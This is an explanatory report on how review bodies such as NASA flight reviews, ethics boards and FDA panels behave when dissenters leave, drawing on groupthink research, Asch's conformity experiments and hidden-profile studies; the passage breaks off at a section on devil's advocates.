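# Safety Review Bodies That Lose Their Dissenters: What Groupthink Research Predicts About Blocking a Launch

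## What a safety review body does and what groupthink means

Organisations that take large risks often use review bodies, which are committees, councils or boards that examine a risky decision before anyone carries it out. A review body may be part of the organisation or chosen by it. NASA polled its senior officials before each space shuttle flight. Hospitals and universities send experiments on human subjects to an ethics board, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts questions about new drugs to panels of outside experts, and the companies that build the most capable AI systems have their own safety committees.

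The membership of such a body changes, and sometimes the people most likely to object leave. A director, auditor, regulator or employee then has to judge whether the remaining members would still stop the launch of a rocket, clinical trial or product when they should. People usually look for an answer in research on groupthink, the tendency of close groups to put agreement ahead of careful thinking.

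### What it means to block a launch

Blocking a launch means refusing it or holding it until its sponsors meet stated conditions. American law gives both powers to institutional review boards, the ethics boards that review research on human subjects. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB Functions and Operations*, a board may approve a study, require changes before approving it, or disapprove it. Hospital officials may turn down a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that it has not. The board can also suspend or end its approval later if researchers ignore its requirements or if subjects are unexpectedly and seriously harmed. These rules give the board a veto, the power to stop a decision without anyone else's agreement. Much of the veto's use may not look like refusal, because a demand for a safer procedure or a clearer consent form delays the study and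 changes it.

The board can block a study, but no single member can. Approval at a full meeting requires a majority of the members present, who must include at least one person whose main concerns are outside science. The chair or an experienced reviewer may approve a minimal-risk study alone but cannot disapprove one alone. A member who objects and persuades nobody therefore loses, so most of that member's influence has to come through other members' votes.

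An advisory body has less power because the decision-maker may lawfully and openly override its objection. The FDA's expert panels are advisory. Under *Purpose of proceedings before an advisory committee*, another part of the Code of Federal Regulations, the agency's Commissioner has sole discretion over any matter that a panel considers. The Institute of Medicine's *Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (1992) likewise states that the panels have no authority to commit the agency, or any private party, to a course of action.

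In June 2006, NASA's Administrator, Michael Griffin, openly overrode two senior officials who had voted against a flight of the shuttle Discovery. Kestenbaum (2006) reported for the American radio network NPR that hundreds of people attended the flight readiness review and about 20 senior officials voted at the end. The chief engineer, Chris Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, voted "no go." They were worried about 37 small pieces of insulating foam on the fuel tank, because foam from Columbia's tank had fatally damaged that shuttle three years earlier. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch* reports that both men signed the flight certificate but crossed out the words above their names saying they concurred, and wrote in their reasons.

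Their objection did not stop the launch, but it left a written record on the certificate of who had accepted the risk and over whose advice. O'Connor said he had voted no partly to make sure the decision went up to Griffin. The case was a fairly mild test of the system, because neither dissenter wanted to appeal and both thought the risk was unacceptable for the vehicle but not for the crew. The astronauts could shelter on the space station until a rescue flight came.

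### Four ways to lose a dissenter

In this report, a dissenter is a member who is much more willing than the others to object to a decision the rest favour. An organisation can lose a dissenter who resigns, is removed, is reassigned when managers reorganise a team, or stays on but stops speaking up.

In February 2003, two days after the space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way home, the New York Times reported that NASA had dismissed five members and two consultants from its Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a group of outside experts, the year before, and that a sixth member had resigned in anger. The panel had nine seats, according to The Independent's *Sacked safety experts turn on Nasa over cuts*. Its chairman, Richard Blomberg, had told Congress in April 2002 that the current approach was "planting the seeds for future danger".

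NASA denied that it had fired anyone. According to Government Executive's *NASA denies allegations surrounding dismissal of safety advisers* (2003), the agency said that it wanted fresh expertise and that a six-year term limit had ended the service of members who had sat for an average of 12 years. NASA adopted that limit in April 2001, almost a year before the panel's critical report of March 2002, which counts against the idea that it was punishing the panel for the report. But a neutral rule can remove the same people as a purge. Several of the replacements were well qualified but also closer to the shuttle programme under review, because they had worked in it. They included a former shuttle commander and an engineer who had directed shuttle processing.

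Members of a review body sometimes resign for reasons other than protest. Nine members of the reconstituted panel resigned together in September 2003, after Congress and the investigators of the Columbia accident had criticised it. CBS News' *NASA Safety Panel Members Quit* quoted the cover letter, in which the chair wrote that the resignations would give NASA and Congress the freedom to "revitalize the panel".

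Counting only departures misses dissenters who are reassigned and those who stay but keep quiet. When a manager merges two teams or dissolves one, a person who used to review launches may end up working on something else. This is harder to notice than a departure because nobody has left the organisation and there may be no vacancy to explain. Silence doesn't change the membership list at all. In a survey of company directors by the accounting firm PwC (2019), 43% said it was difficult to voice a dissenting view in the boardroom. The figure is old, and finding it difficult to dissent is not the same as staying silent, but it suggests how much disagreement a board with no vacancies might conceal.

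The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of the choice an unhappy member faces in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). The member can leave, which he called exit, or stay and press for change, which he called voice. Someone who has left can no longer argue in meetings, and someone who still hopes to win the argument has a reason to stay. Hirschman at first assumed that exit generally required no sacrifice, except where loyalty held people back, while voice took time, effort and perhaps money, so the comparison favoured leaving. Loyal members put up with more before they leave, and may use the extra time to object. Hirschman later thought he had underrated voice, because the effort it takes can become a benefit, as it does for people who value taking part.

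What a member of a review body risks by leaving or objecting depends on their position. An unpaid outside adviser can leave with little to lose. An employee on an internal committee may lose a salary by leaving and a promotion by objecting, so the safest course is to stay and keep quiet. Loyal members may do the same out of attachment. Members can also combine exit and voice by resigning with a public letter. A credible threat to resign can make colleagues listen, but only until the member carries it out. After that, any influence the member still has comes from outside the body.

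### Janis's model of groupthink

Hirschman's scheme explains why an objector might leave, but it explains less about why members who have doubts stay and vote yes. The psychologist Irving Janis tried to explain this in a 1971 article, *Groupthink*. His main example was the Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 landing in Cuba by exiles whom the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had organised. President Kennedy had approved the landing after discussing it with some of the ablest advisers in Washington. Janis turned the article into a book in 1972 and revised it in 1982. He drew the theory from a handful of American foreign-policy disasters and compared them with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis.

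Janis defined groupthink as a way of thinking that takes hold in a cohesive group when the members' striving for agreement overrides their realistic appraisal of the alternatives. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, sets out each element of the 1982 version, which is a causal chain. Certain conditions produce a drive towards agreement, and that drive produces visible symptoms and faulty decision-making. These lower the chance of a good outcome, though a group suffering from groupthink can still reach one by luck.

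The conditions fall into three groups:

- Cohesion, the strength of members' attachment to the group or to one another. Janis held that groupthink needs at least a moderate degree of it, but that cohesion alone does not suffice.
- Structural faults. The group may have little contact with outsiders, or lack any habit of methodical procedure, or consist of people with similar backgrounds and beliefs. It may also have directive leadership, meaning a leader who states a preferred answer early and steers the group to it.
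- A provocative situation. Members face a serious outside threat and see little hope of a better solution than the leader's, or their confidence is low for the moment because of a recent failure, a task that seems too hard, or a choice with no morally acceptable option.

These lead to a striving for agreement, which has eight symptoms. Janis sorted them into three types: overestimation of the group (the first two below), closed-mindedness (the next two) and pressure towards uniformity (the last four). The main figures in his account of the Bay of Pigs are Secretary of State Dean Rusk, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, Attorney General Robert Kennedy (the President's brother) and Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on President Kennedy's staff who opposed the plan.

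| Symptom | What members do | At the Bay of Pigs, according to Janis |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of invulnerability | Accept extreme risks and miss clear warnings | They believed they could hide the American role, even after news of the plan leaked |
| Belief in the group's morality | Leave ethical questions unasked | Senator Fulbright spoke against the plan by invitation, and Kennedy went on to the next item |
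| Collective rationalisation | Explain warnings away | Janis takes his examples from Vietnam and Pearl Harbor instead |
| Stereotypes of opponents | Treat the other side as weak or stupid | They thought obsolete bombers could destroy Castro's air force and a small brigade could hold off his army |
| Self-censorship | Keep doubts to themselves | Schlesinger objected in a memorandum and said little in the meetings |
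| Illusion of unanimity | Take silence for agreement | Kennedy, Rusk and McNamara held widely differing assumptions about the plan |
| Direct pressure on dissenters | Make objecting uncomfortable | Kennedy let the CIA rebut each doubt at once, and did not call on Schlesinger in the crucial vote |
| Mindguards | Shield the leader and the group from unwelcome facts | Robert Kennedy told Schlesinger to stop pushing; Rusk did not pass on the objections of three officials |

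Groupthink leads to seven defects in decision-making. The group considers too few alternatives and too few of its own objectives. It fails to examine the risks of its preferred option or reconsider options it has rejected. It searches poorly for information, favours information that supports its choice, and makes no plan in case things go wrong. An auditor can look for several of these defects in a launch file. In 2006, NASA officials had a plan to shelter and rescue the crew, so their review avoided at least the last defect.

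Janis did not regard one or two symptoms as a diagnosis. He later wrote that practically all of them should be present, together with the prior conditions and the defects. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, complains that popular usage has dropped this requirement. Some people use the word for any excessive striving for agreement, which psychologists had described well before Janis, and others for whatever went on in a group before a bad result, which makes the theory true by definition. Aldag adds that Janis meant it for decisions under severe stress, so its application to a routine monthly committee is already a stretch. (Experiments have given the full model only patchy support.)

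In his 1971 article, Janis described groupthink as the unintended suppression of critical thought by people who have absorbed their group's norms, and contrasted it with deliberate silence from fear of punishment. He even expected members of a cohesive group to fear punishment less, because they feel accepted. The two can be hard to separate, since his symptoms of groupthink include direct pressure on dissenters. But the distinction matters for review bodies, because protection from reprisal would help a committee whose members privately think a launch is unsafe and are afraid to say so, but might do nothing for one whose members have sincerely persuaded themselves that it is safe.

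The groupthink model does not treat departures as a separate factor. They would presumably contribute to the structural faults it does include, since a group that loses its critics becomes more alike in outlook and may lose its contacts with outsiders. Departures also make the symptoms harder to detect. Pressure on dissenters, self-censorship and mindguarding all require someone with doubts, and much of the evidence for them at the Bay of Pigs comes from the treatment of one man, Schlesinger. Had he left the White House beforehand, the meetings would have shown fewer of these symptoms, but the plan would have been no better. Calm, courteous meetings should therefore not count in a review body's favor if it has recently lost its objectors.

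### What an outsider can judge

The most direct evidence would come from watching a safety review body consider a launch that it ought to stop. Such cases are rare, organisations usually keep the discussion confidential, and people may dispute for years whether the launch should have gone ahead.

The number of launches a review body has refused is a poor measure of how strict it is. The political scientists Cameron and McCarty (2004) describe veto bargaining, in which a proposer makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to a receiver, as when a subordinate brings a superior an alternative to current policy. A proposer who can guess what the receiver will reject has good reason to change the offer first. A body that has refused nothing for years may therefore approve whatever it is given, or it may be so reliably strict that nobody brings it an unsafe launch.

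Votes alone can miss most of what a company board does. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, in *What do Boards Really Do?*, studied the minutes of board meetings at eleven firms. The boards disagreed with the chief executive only 3.3% of the time, and they saw only one option on 99% of the issues. Yet in 63% of the meetings they asked for more information or an update, took some initiative, or declined to vote the chief executive's way. These boards were dealing with ordinary business, so the percentages are not a benchmark for a safety committee.

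Willingness to block a launch is hard to see, so an outsider has to judge the conditions that make it likely. One is the body's composition, which includes who sits on it, who has left, and whether any remaining member would offer authentic dissent, meaning an objection from someone who believes it rather than from a member assigned to argue the other side. Another is the reporting line, meaning the person or board that a reviewer answers to and that sets the reviewer's pay, budget and tenure. A committee of sceptics may still give way if the executive who wants the launch also decides whether they keep their posts.

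The remaining condition is tolerance of dissent, which covers what happens to members who object and what other members expect would happen if they objected too. Psychologists use the term psychological safety for members' shared belief that they will not suffer for speaking up. A written policy against retaliation is weak evidence of this belief. Members' answers to a confidential survey and the later careers of people who voted no are better evidence.

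## Which groupthink warning signs have evidence behind them

Janis's model includes many warning signs that an outsider could look for, from close friendships among members to a leader who speaks first. The evidence for them is sparse and uneven. *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (Turner and Pratkanis, 1998) counts fewer than two dozen empirical studies, roughly one for each year since Janis proposed the theory. In these studies, directive leadership has the most support, the lack of a methodical procedure has some, and cohesion, which Janis thought essential, has very little.

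### Evidence from government decisions

Much of the case research goes back to the few government decisions that Janis used to build the model. The most rigorous of these studies, according to Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, is *Assessing Political Group Dynamics* (1992) by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and four colleagues. They took ten decisions, seven that Janis had analysed and three that he had suggested as candidates, and rated each with a Q-sort. In a Q-sort, a rater takes a fixed set of statements about a group and sorts them into piles, from least to most true of that group. Because the rater has to rank the statements against one another, it isn't possible to agree with all the damning ones. (The version for organisations that Peterson, Owens and Martorana (1999) describe in *The Group Dynamics Q-Sort in Organizational Research* has 100 items.)

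Tetlock's team did a sort for each book or article about a case, from its author's point of view. They compared each sort with the pattern for a perfect example of groupthink and the pattern for careful, vigilant decision-making. The sorts matched Janis's classification of all seven of his cases. Of the three new cases, the sorts placed only Neville Chamberlain's appeasement of Nazi Germany with groupthink. The other two were President Ford's rescue of the crew of the Mayaguez, a ship that Cambodian forces had seized, and President Carter's failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran.

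The team also estimated the strength of each link in Janis's causal chain. Structural and procedural faults were strongly linked to the striving for agreement, while cohesion and a provocative situation were only weakly linked to it. Because the analysis combined the faults into one factor, it cannot show whether directive leadership, insulation, poor procedure or similarity among members accounted for the strong link.

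McCauley (1989), in *The Nature of Social Influence in Groupthink*, reexamined Janis's cases to try to identify which warning signs distinguish groupthink from good decision-making. He split the Cuban missile crisis into two decisions, the quick agreement on a military response and the careful choice of a blockade, and counted only the first as groupthink. This left six decisions with groupthink and two without. All eight groups were cohesive and under outside threat, so neither condition could distinguish the bad decisions from the good. The best predictors were insulation, directive leadership and members' similar backgrounds.

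The margin was small, though. In *Beyond Fiasco*, Aldag and Fuller (1993) counted how often the six remaining conditions on McCauley's list appeared. They were present 21 times out of 36 in the groupthink decisions and 5 times out of 12 in the other two decisions. Without Watergate, where all six were present, the count for the groupthink decisions falls to 15 out of 30.

McCauley found compliance in the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions, meaning that members agreed in public without being privately persuaded. In the other four groupthink decisions, members had come to accept the group's view. A confidential vote would presumably expose doubts only where members were complying.

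Herek, Janis and Huth (1987) scored 19 international crises for Janis's seven defects in decision-making and found that decisions with more defects turned out worse for American interests. Schafer and Crichlow (1996) built on that work in *Antecedents of groupthink* by examining what correlated with the defects. They found that two of Janis's prior conditions did, the lack of a tradition of impartial leadership and the lack of methodical procedures, along with all three of his types of symptom. Similar backgrounds among members and a recent failure did not.

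McCauley's eight decisions suggest that similarity among members is a warning sign, but the 19 crises suggest that it isn't. If a review body's critics have left and the remaining members share the same training and career, an outsider therefore can't infer much from that similarity. Whether losing a particular objector does harm is a separate question, which researchers have studied with different experiments.

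### What directive leaders do in the laboratory

Unlike historical cases, experiments can show what would have happened under another leader. Esser reviewed eleven laboratory studies of groupthink, five of them on leadership: Flowers (1977), Fodor and Smith (1982), Leana (1985), Moorhead and Montanari (1986) and Richardson (1994).

| Study | Source of the difference in leadership | Groups with directive or power-seeking leaders |
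|---|---|---|
| Flowers | Researchers trained leaders to press for their own solution or to stay open | Proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts |
| Fodor and Smith | Leaders scored high or low on the need for power | Mentioned fewer facts and considered fewer proposals |
| Leana | Leaders were directive or encouraged participation | Discussed fewer solutions and tended to accept the leader's |
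| Moorhead and Montanari | Leaders emerged without the researchers' influence | Discouraged dissent more, but considered more alternatives |
| Richardson | Researchers trained a group member to lead in one style or the other | Reported more self-censorship, mentioned fewer facts and decided faster |

The results are fairly consistent, apart from the extra alternatives in Moorhead and Montanari's groups. In Leana's study, members under a directive leader went along with the leader's solution but privately agreed with it less than members of other groups did. McCauley saw the same kind of compliance at the Bay of Pigs. Richardson also compared groups by their members' predisposition to conform and found that it made no difference. The leader's conduct seems to be a better warning sign than the members' temperament, though only one experiment supports this.

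Aldag and Fuller accept that directive leadership has the most consistent support, but they think part of the result is true by definition. If a leader pushes one option and closes off discussion of the others, the group's survey of alternatives will be incomplete. This objection is weaker against studies that counted the facts members shared. Flowers, Fodor and Smith, and Leana gave each member information that nobody else in the group had, so observers could record whether the member shared it. A leader can favour an option without anyone withholding a fact, so the drop in shared facts under directive leaders is a real finding.

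It is less clear whether the groups made worse decisions. Turner and Pratkanis cite the same three experiments as showing no harm to performance. But Flowers did not measure the quality of the decisions, and Leana's task, ranking six employees for layoff, had no objective score. The safest reading is that directive leadership reduces the information a group hears before it decides. That is still a serious problem for a safety review, because the reason to stop a launch may be a fact that only one engineer knows.

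### Procedure, accountability and outside contact

The support for methodical procedure is weaker. Courtright (1978) told some student groups that arguing was the best way to solve a problem, and told others that they had to cooperate and that time was short. Highly cohesive groups given the second instruction disagreed least, but Turner and Pratkanis point out that people generally limit their discussion when an experimenter tells them to. Callaway and Esser (1984) found no effect of procedure at first. When they regrouped their teams by the members' own ratings of cohesion, highly cohesive teams without a proper procedure disagreed least and made the worst decisions. That result deserves less weight because it appeared only after the data were re-sorted. Callaway, Marriott and Esser (1985) found that procedure made groups slower but no better.

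One real case is consistent with the positive results. Neck and Moorhead (1992) studied the jury in the carmaker John DeLorean's drug trafficking trial. Five of Janis's seven prior conditions for groupthink were present, but the jury had a methodical procedure and no directive leader, and they found no symptoms of groupthink. Procedures can also do harm. In an experiment by Kameda and Sugimori (1993), groups that had to be unanimous made poorer decisions than groups that decided by majority, so a unanimity rule may not protect a dissenter.

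Marceline Kroon and her colleagues tested whether groups decide differently when members expect to answer for the decision, a condition missing from Janis's list. In *Managing Group Decision Making Processes* (1991), 140 students played prison administrators dealing with the aftermath of a riot. Some expected to answer for the decision individually, some as a group, and the rest not at all. Groups with either kind of accountability found it harder to agree. Their members tried more often to influence one another, shared influence more equally and chose less risky options. Individual accountability had the stronger effect. In a further experiment in 1992, however, Kroon and her colleagues found similar results only in groups of men.

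Most experiments in this field count options or facts, so the finding on risk is unusually close to what a review body does. But Kroon's team expected accountability to help groups that agree quickly because they dread failure, not those that agree because they are sure of success. A company about to launch a product it is proud of sounds more like the second case.

Moorhead and Montanari ran the only laboratory test of insulation from outside contact. Insulated groups considered fewer alternatives and made poorer decisions, as Janis predicted. Contrary to his theory, they also felt more vulnerable and consulted experts more often. McCauley's analysis supports insulation as a predictor, so it stays on the list as a tentative warning sign.

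### Why friendliness is a poor warning sign

Researchers have tried to produce cohesion by putting friends together, telling strangers that their personalities matched, offering a prize to the best group and using teams that had already worked together. Flowers found no effect of cohesion, and neither did Fodor and Smith. Studies by Leana, by Moorhead and Montanari, and by a team under Marlene Turner (1992) found less self-censorship in cohesive groups, contrary to Janis's prediction.

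Mullen and colleagues (1994) pooled nine laboratory tests in a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of separate studies, and found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions. They did see hints of a harmful effect in large groups whose members were bound by personal liking rather than by pride in the group or commitment to its task. Turner's team defends Janis by arguing that most experimenters never got their subjects to see themselves as a group. That may be right, but an auditor can't make much use of a condition that researchers struggle to recognise or create. *In no uncertain terms* (2023) reports more recent experiments in which cohesion did not affect group decisions when uncertainty was low. An early analysis in the same paper suggested that groups in which no leader emerged decided worse, so the problem with directive leadership is presumably that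 the leader steers the group, not that the group has a leader.

The loyalty that matters may be to the person in charge. Raven (1974) concluded that Nixon's advisers in the Watergate affair had little liking for one another and held together through loyalty to him. 't Hart (1990) saw something similar in the Iran–Contra affair, where Reagan's staff complied in advance with what they thought he wanted. These are interpretations of two scandals, and no experiment in Esser's review isolated loyalty to a leader, but they suggest asking whom a group's members are loyal to.

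### A test in working teams

Nearly all the experiments used students and invented problems. In *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations*, Choi and Kim (1999) instead surveyed 108 employees in 30 teams at five large corporations. Each team picked a crisis it had been through in the past year. The members then separately filled in questionnaires about how the team had decided, what it had done and how well things had turned out.

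If groupthink were a single condition, its symptoms would rise and fall together. The six symptoms that Choi and Kim measured did not. They fell into two clusters:

- Concurrence seeking combined pressure on dissenters, self-censorship and explaining away contrary information. Teams that scored higher on it reported more defects in their decision-making (a correlation of .44, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Its link to poor performance was too weak to distinguish from chance.
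- Group identity combined belief in the group's morality, an illusion of unanimity and an illusion of invulnerability. Teams that scored higher on it reported fewer defects and better performance, with a correlation of .47 for performance.

The second result is surprising, because Janis regarded all six as symptoms of groupthink, but there are several reasons to discount it. The employees rated their own performance after the crisis, when a team that had come through well would naturally remember itself as united and capable. Choi and Kim tried to limit this problem by splitting each team in two and comparing one half's rating of identity with the other half's rating of performance, which reduced the correlation from .65 to .47. But the teams averaged only 3.6 respondents, so each half was about two people who had lived through the same events as the other half. With 30 teams, the margin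 of error around .47 runs from roughly .13 to .71. Answers to the three identity questions were also not very consistent with one another, with a reliability of .45, when researchers usually want at least .70.

The wording raises a further doubt. Members were asked whether they completely agreed with the chosen solution and whether they were confident of producing good ones. A team with an excellent plan would answer yes to both, so the survey could not separate an illusion of unanimity from real agreement. These teams also had to carry out their decisions, which confidence helps people do, whereas a review body only has to judge somebody else's plan.

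The study still gives a reason to treat the symptoms separately. Pride and confidence may be harmless, while members criticising questioners and swallowing objections is a bad sign however the group feels. *Mediating Role of Intra-Team Conflict between Paternalistic Leadership and Decision-Making Quality*, a 2022 survey with 312 respondents, is consistent with this. It covered crisis management teams at Chinese universities during the COVID-19 pandemic. Reported decision quality was higher where members disagreed more about the task itself (a correlation of .61) and lower under more authoritarian leaders (−.38). Like the earlier study, the survey is weakened by its reliance on self-report.

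### The objection that the model fits only known failures

Aldag and Fuller's deepest objection is that Janis built the model mainly on disasters, and that many later researchers have also started from failures. People who know that a decision failed tend to infer that the group made it badly, so they will find signs of groupthink in the record. A collection of failures also cannot show whether successful groups had the same features. Some of these features, such as pressure to reach consensus and belief that the decision is right, are common in groups of every kind.

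In the dispute over Watergate, Raven reported that the 12 people around Nixon were not close. Janis replied that the real decision-makers were a core of five who were close. Janis may have been right, but an analyst who can choose a group's boundaries after the event can usually find a cohesive group.

Esser defends the theory by arguing that it is too early to judge it, because researchers have no agreed way to produce cohesion and no reliable measure of the symptoms. He and a colleague had earlier offered a second defence, suggesting that groupthink be treated as a syndrome, which an observer can recognise without finding every element. This second defence protects the theory but makes it very hard to refute, and Janis himself did not accept such a loose test.

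A better reply to the hindsight objection is to compare good decisions with bad ones. Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, coded 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993 and had 21 foreign-policy experts rate the outcomes. Group structure and information handling were related to the outcomes, while stress and shortage of time mattered very little. Tetlock's team classed the Mayaguez and Iran rescues as vigilant although both were embarrassments, so the raters had not simply labelled every failure groupthink. Hindsight could still have affected the coding in these studies, because the coders worked from written case histories.

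That reply defends parts of the model but leaves its full causal chain unsupported. Park (2000), in *A comprehensive empirical investigation of the relationships among variables*, ran an experiment that covered all the model's variables. According to Aldag's 2022 article, only 2 of its 23 predictions held up, and 7 had significant results in the opposite direction. Aldag adds that the shortage of research has since become more apparent, and recent studies have tended to test parts of the theory or stop using it as a diagnosis. One of them, *The Effects of Rudeness on NICU Medical Teams* (2022), which covers neonatal intensive care staff, argues that there is no evidence that groupthink is a single underlying condition. It recommends rating a group on its practices instead, such as whether it draws on members' different views.

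An auditor should be wary of groupthink scores. Esser describes a commercial questionnaire with five questions for each of the eight symptoms. The reliability of the symptom scales ranged from .02 to .46, so answers to questions about the same symptom barely agreed. An auditor also has no basis for adding up warning signs, since Turner and Pratkanis found no published evidence that groupthink gets worse as more of Janis's conditions are present.

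### Predictions that survive

Friendliness, outside pressure and a recent failure can come off the checklist, and similar backgrounds are too uncertain a warning sign to rely on. The five remaining predictions follow, roughly in order of the evidence for them.

1. A body whose chair or sponsoring executive states a preference early will hear fewer facts and options. Check the minutes and the papers sent out beforehand for who spoke first and whether a recommendation came before the discussion.
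2. A body that has no methodical procedure will make more of the errors Janis listed. Check whether each launch file records the alternatives, the objections and a plan for failure, including the files for launches that everyone liked.
3. Where members criticise questioners, keep objections to themselves or explain away bad news, the review will be poorer, however confident or cheerful the group is. Ask members confidentially about their own silence, because they cannot observe anyone else's, and trace what happened to the last test result that contradicted the plan.
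4. Members who expect to answer individually for a decision will argue more and accept less risk. Check for named votes with written reasons. Expect less from this where everyone is already sure that the launch will succeed.
5. A body with little outside contact will consider fewer alternatives. Count the outside experts it heard before its recent decisions, and check whether any of them disagreed with the plan.

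## What changes in a group when its dissenter leaves

A single dissenting vote rarely settles the outcome on a body of seven or nine members. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth told Schlitz in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that the majority on a jury's first ballot predicts the final verdict almost 90% of the time. Many of those majorities are presumably right, so the figure doesn't measure only the pressure to conform, but it suggests that lone objectors seldom win everyone else over.

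In experiments, a single dissenter can change how others in a group behave, even when the dissenter is wrong. People find it easier to voice doubts once someone else has objected, and groups whose members disagree bring up more facts. When the dissenter leaves, the group may lose both benefits as well as the dissenter's vote.

### An ally for people with doubts

The best-known evidence comes from experiments on judging the length of lines. Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, put a male college student in a group of seven to nine and asked each person to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. The others were working with the experimenter, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer. In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch (1956) reports that the student spoke next to last. The others were told not to argue with him, look straight at him or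 pretend to be surprised, so the pressure came from their agreement rather than from threats or ridicule.

People who judged the lines alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time. The 123 subjects who faced a unanimous majority went along with it in 36.8% of their answers. About a quarter of them never gave in, while some gave in nearly every time. Most answers were still correct, which textbooks have tended to play down, according to The Psychologist. Later versions varied the number of opponents and gave the subject a partner.

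| What the subject faced | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| One opponent | 3.6% |
| Two opponents | 13.6% |
| Three opponents | 31.8% |
| Fifteen opponents | 31.2% |
| A majority, plus a partner who answered correctly | A quarter of the rate under a unanimous majority |
| A majority, plus a dissenter who was less wrong than the majority | About a third below the rate under a unanimous majority |
| A majority, plus a dissenter who was even more wrong than the majority | 9% |

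In conformity experiments, adding opponents beyond three barely increased the pressure on a subject to agree, while a single ally removed most of it. Subjects did much better even when the ally's answers were worse than the majority's, apparently because the ally had shown that disagreement was possible. A member of a review body with a weak objection may therefore make it easier for a colleague with a strong one to speak.

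Two further versions of the experiment come closest to a group losing its dissenter. In one, a partner gave correct answers for six trials, and 18 of 27 subjects stayed completely independent while he did so. When he then joined the majority, the subjects' errors rose abruptly to about the level of people who had faced a unanimous majority from the start, so having resisted earlier with an ally did not help them resist alone.

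Asch suspected that the partner's switch to the majority was itself causing some of the errors, so in the other version the partner left the room after six trials instead. Errors rose again, but less than when he switched, so some of his influence lasted after he left. This suggests that a dissenter who stays and starts voting yes may harm colleagues' judgment more than one who leaves.

The comparison has limits. The partner had an innocent reason to leave, whereas a reviewer who resigns after losing an argument sends colleagues a different message. A session in the main experiment took about 20 minutes, so it can't show whether any influence lasts for months. The students were also judging a plain fact among equals, while a reviewer may have good reason to defer to a colleague who knows more about rocket engines.

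A comment on the Association for Psychological Science's *Asch Lives On* describes a replication, run without actors, in which women in the minority conformed and men did not. Conformity was as frequent when the majority was divided as when it was unanimous. If that result held generally, an ally would matter much less than the original experiments imply. A single replication with a different procedure weakens the case for the ally effect but doesn't overturn it.

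An auditor should be careful about asking a body's remaining members whether losing their dissenter has affected it, because they may not know. Asch's subjects felt warmly towards their partner and said he gave them confidence, but they denied that he was the reason for their independence. All the subjects who yielded to the majority underestimated how often they had done so. Confidential interviews about silence are still worth having, but members will probably understate how often they stay silent.

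### Facts that would otherwise stay out of the discussion

An ally helps only if somebody already has a doubt. Sometimes nobody does, because each member has seen only the part of the evidence that makes a launch look safe. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, a situation in which the best option becomes clear only when members pool facts that each holds alone. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) tested whether disagreement helps groups find the best option.

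In one experiment, 135 groups of three students acted as an airline's selection committee and chose one of four candidates for a pilot's job. In the complete file, the best candidate had seven good attributes and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. In 19 groups every member saw the complete file, and all 19 chose the best candidate.

In the other 116 groups, each member saw only six attributes per candidate. The researchers chose these attributes so that the best candidate appeared to have three good and three bad, while each rival appeared to have four good and two bad. In an earlier trial with such partial files, only 11% of people picked the best candidate. The researchers asked each member which candidate they preferred, then used the answers to form the groups.

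| Members' preferences before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, but all preferred wrong candidates | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |

The members who favoured the best candidate had no more information than their colleagues and could not prove their case alone, but they kept that candidate under discussion. Their groups brought up 77% of the facts about the best candidate, compared with 58% in groups whose members favoured different wrong candidates and 46% in groups that agreed.

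Disagreement also made discussions longer and fuller. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available facts, while groups that agreed at the outset took about 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. In one group that agreed, members mentioned no facts and made their choice after comparing preferences and finding that they matched.

There is strong evidence that groups benefit from having someone on the right side, since the gap between 26% and 62% is very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that disagreement helps when everyone is wrong is weaker. The gap between 7% and 26% was barely statistically significant (p = .044), and about three-quarters of the groups that disagreed still chose badly. An earlier experiment by Stasser and Titus (1985) found no such benefit: 12% of groups succeeded when the researchers had tried to create conflict, compared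 with 24% when they had not. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues reply that at most 15 of the 57 groups in that experiment had the intended mix of preferences.

How much the members disagreed made almost no difference. Groups split two to one succeeded 44% of the time, and groups in which all three members wanted different candidates succeeded 43% of the time. In groups this small, at least, one dissenter was enough to provide whatever benefit came from disagreement.

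Two features of the experiment probably made dissent look more useful than it usually is. The researchers told each group that one candidate was clearly the best on the full facts, which gave everyone a reason to keep searching. They also required a unanimous decision, so two members could not outvote the third. Many review bodies have neither feature, and their majorities can end a discussion before the dissenter's questions have uncovered anything.

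Nobody left during the experiment, but the way the researchers divided the facts suggests that a departure can also deprive a group of information. If one member had walked out before saying anything, the other two would have known of five good and three bad attributes for the best candidate, and four of each for every rival. If each good attribute counts as plus one and each bad one as minus one, the best candidate's lead would have shrunk from six points to two. A departing reviewer may likewise take away knowledge of a failed test, unless someone has written it down.

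### Why an assigned critic is a weak substitute

An organisation that has lost its dissenter might appoint someone else as a devil's advocate to argue against each launch, hoping to hear the same arguments with less ill feeling. Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether a devil's advocate has the same effect as an authentic dissenter.

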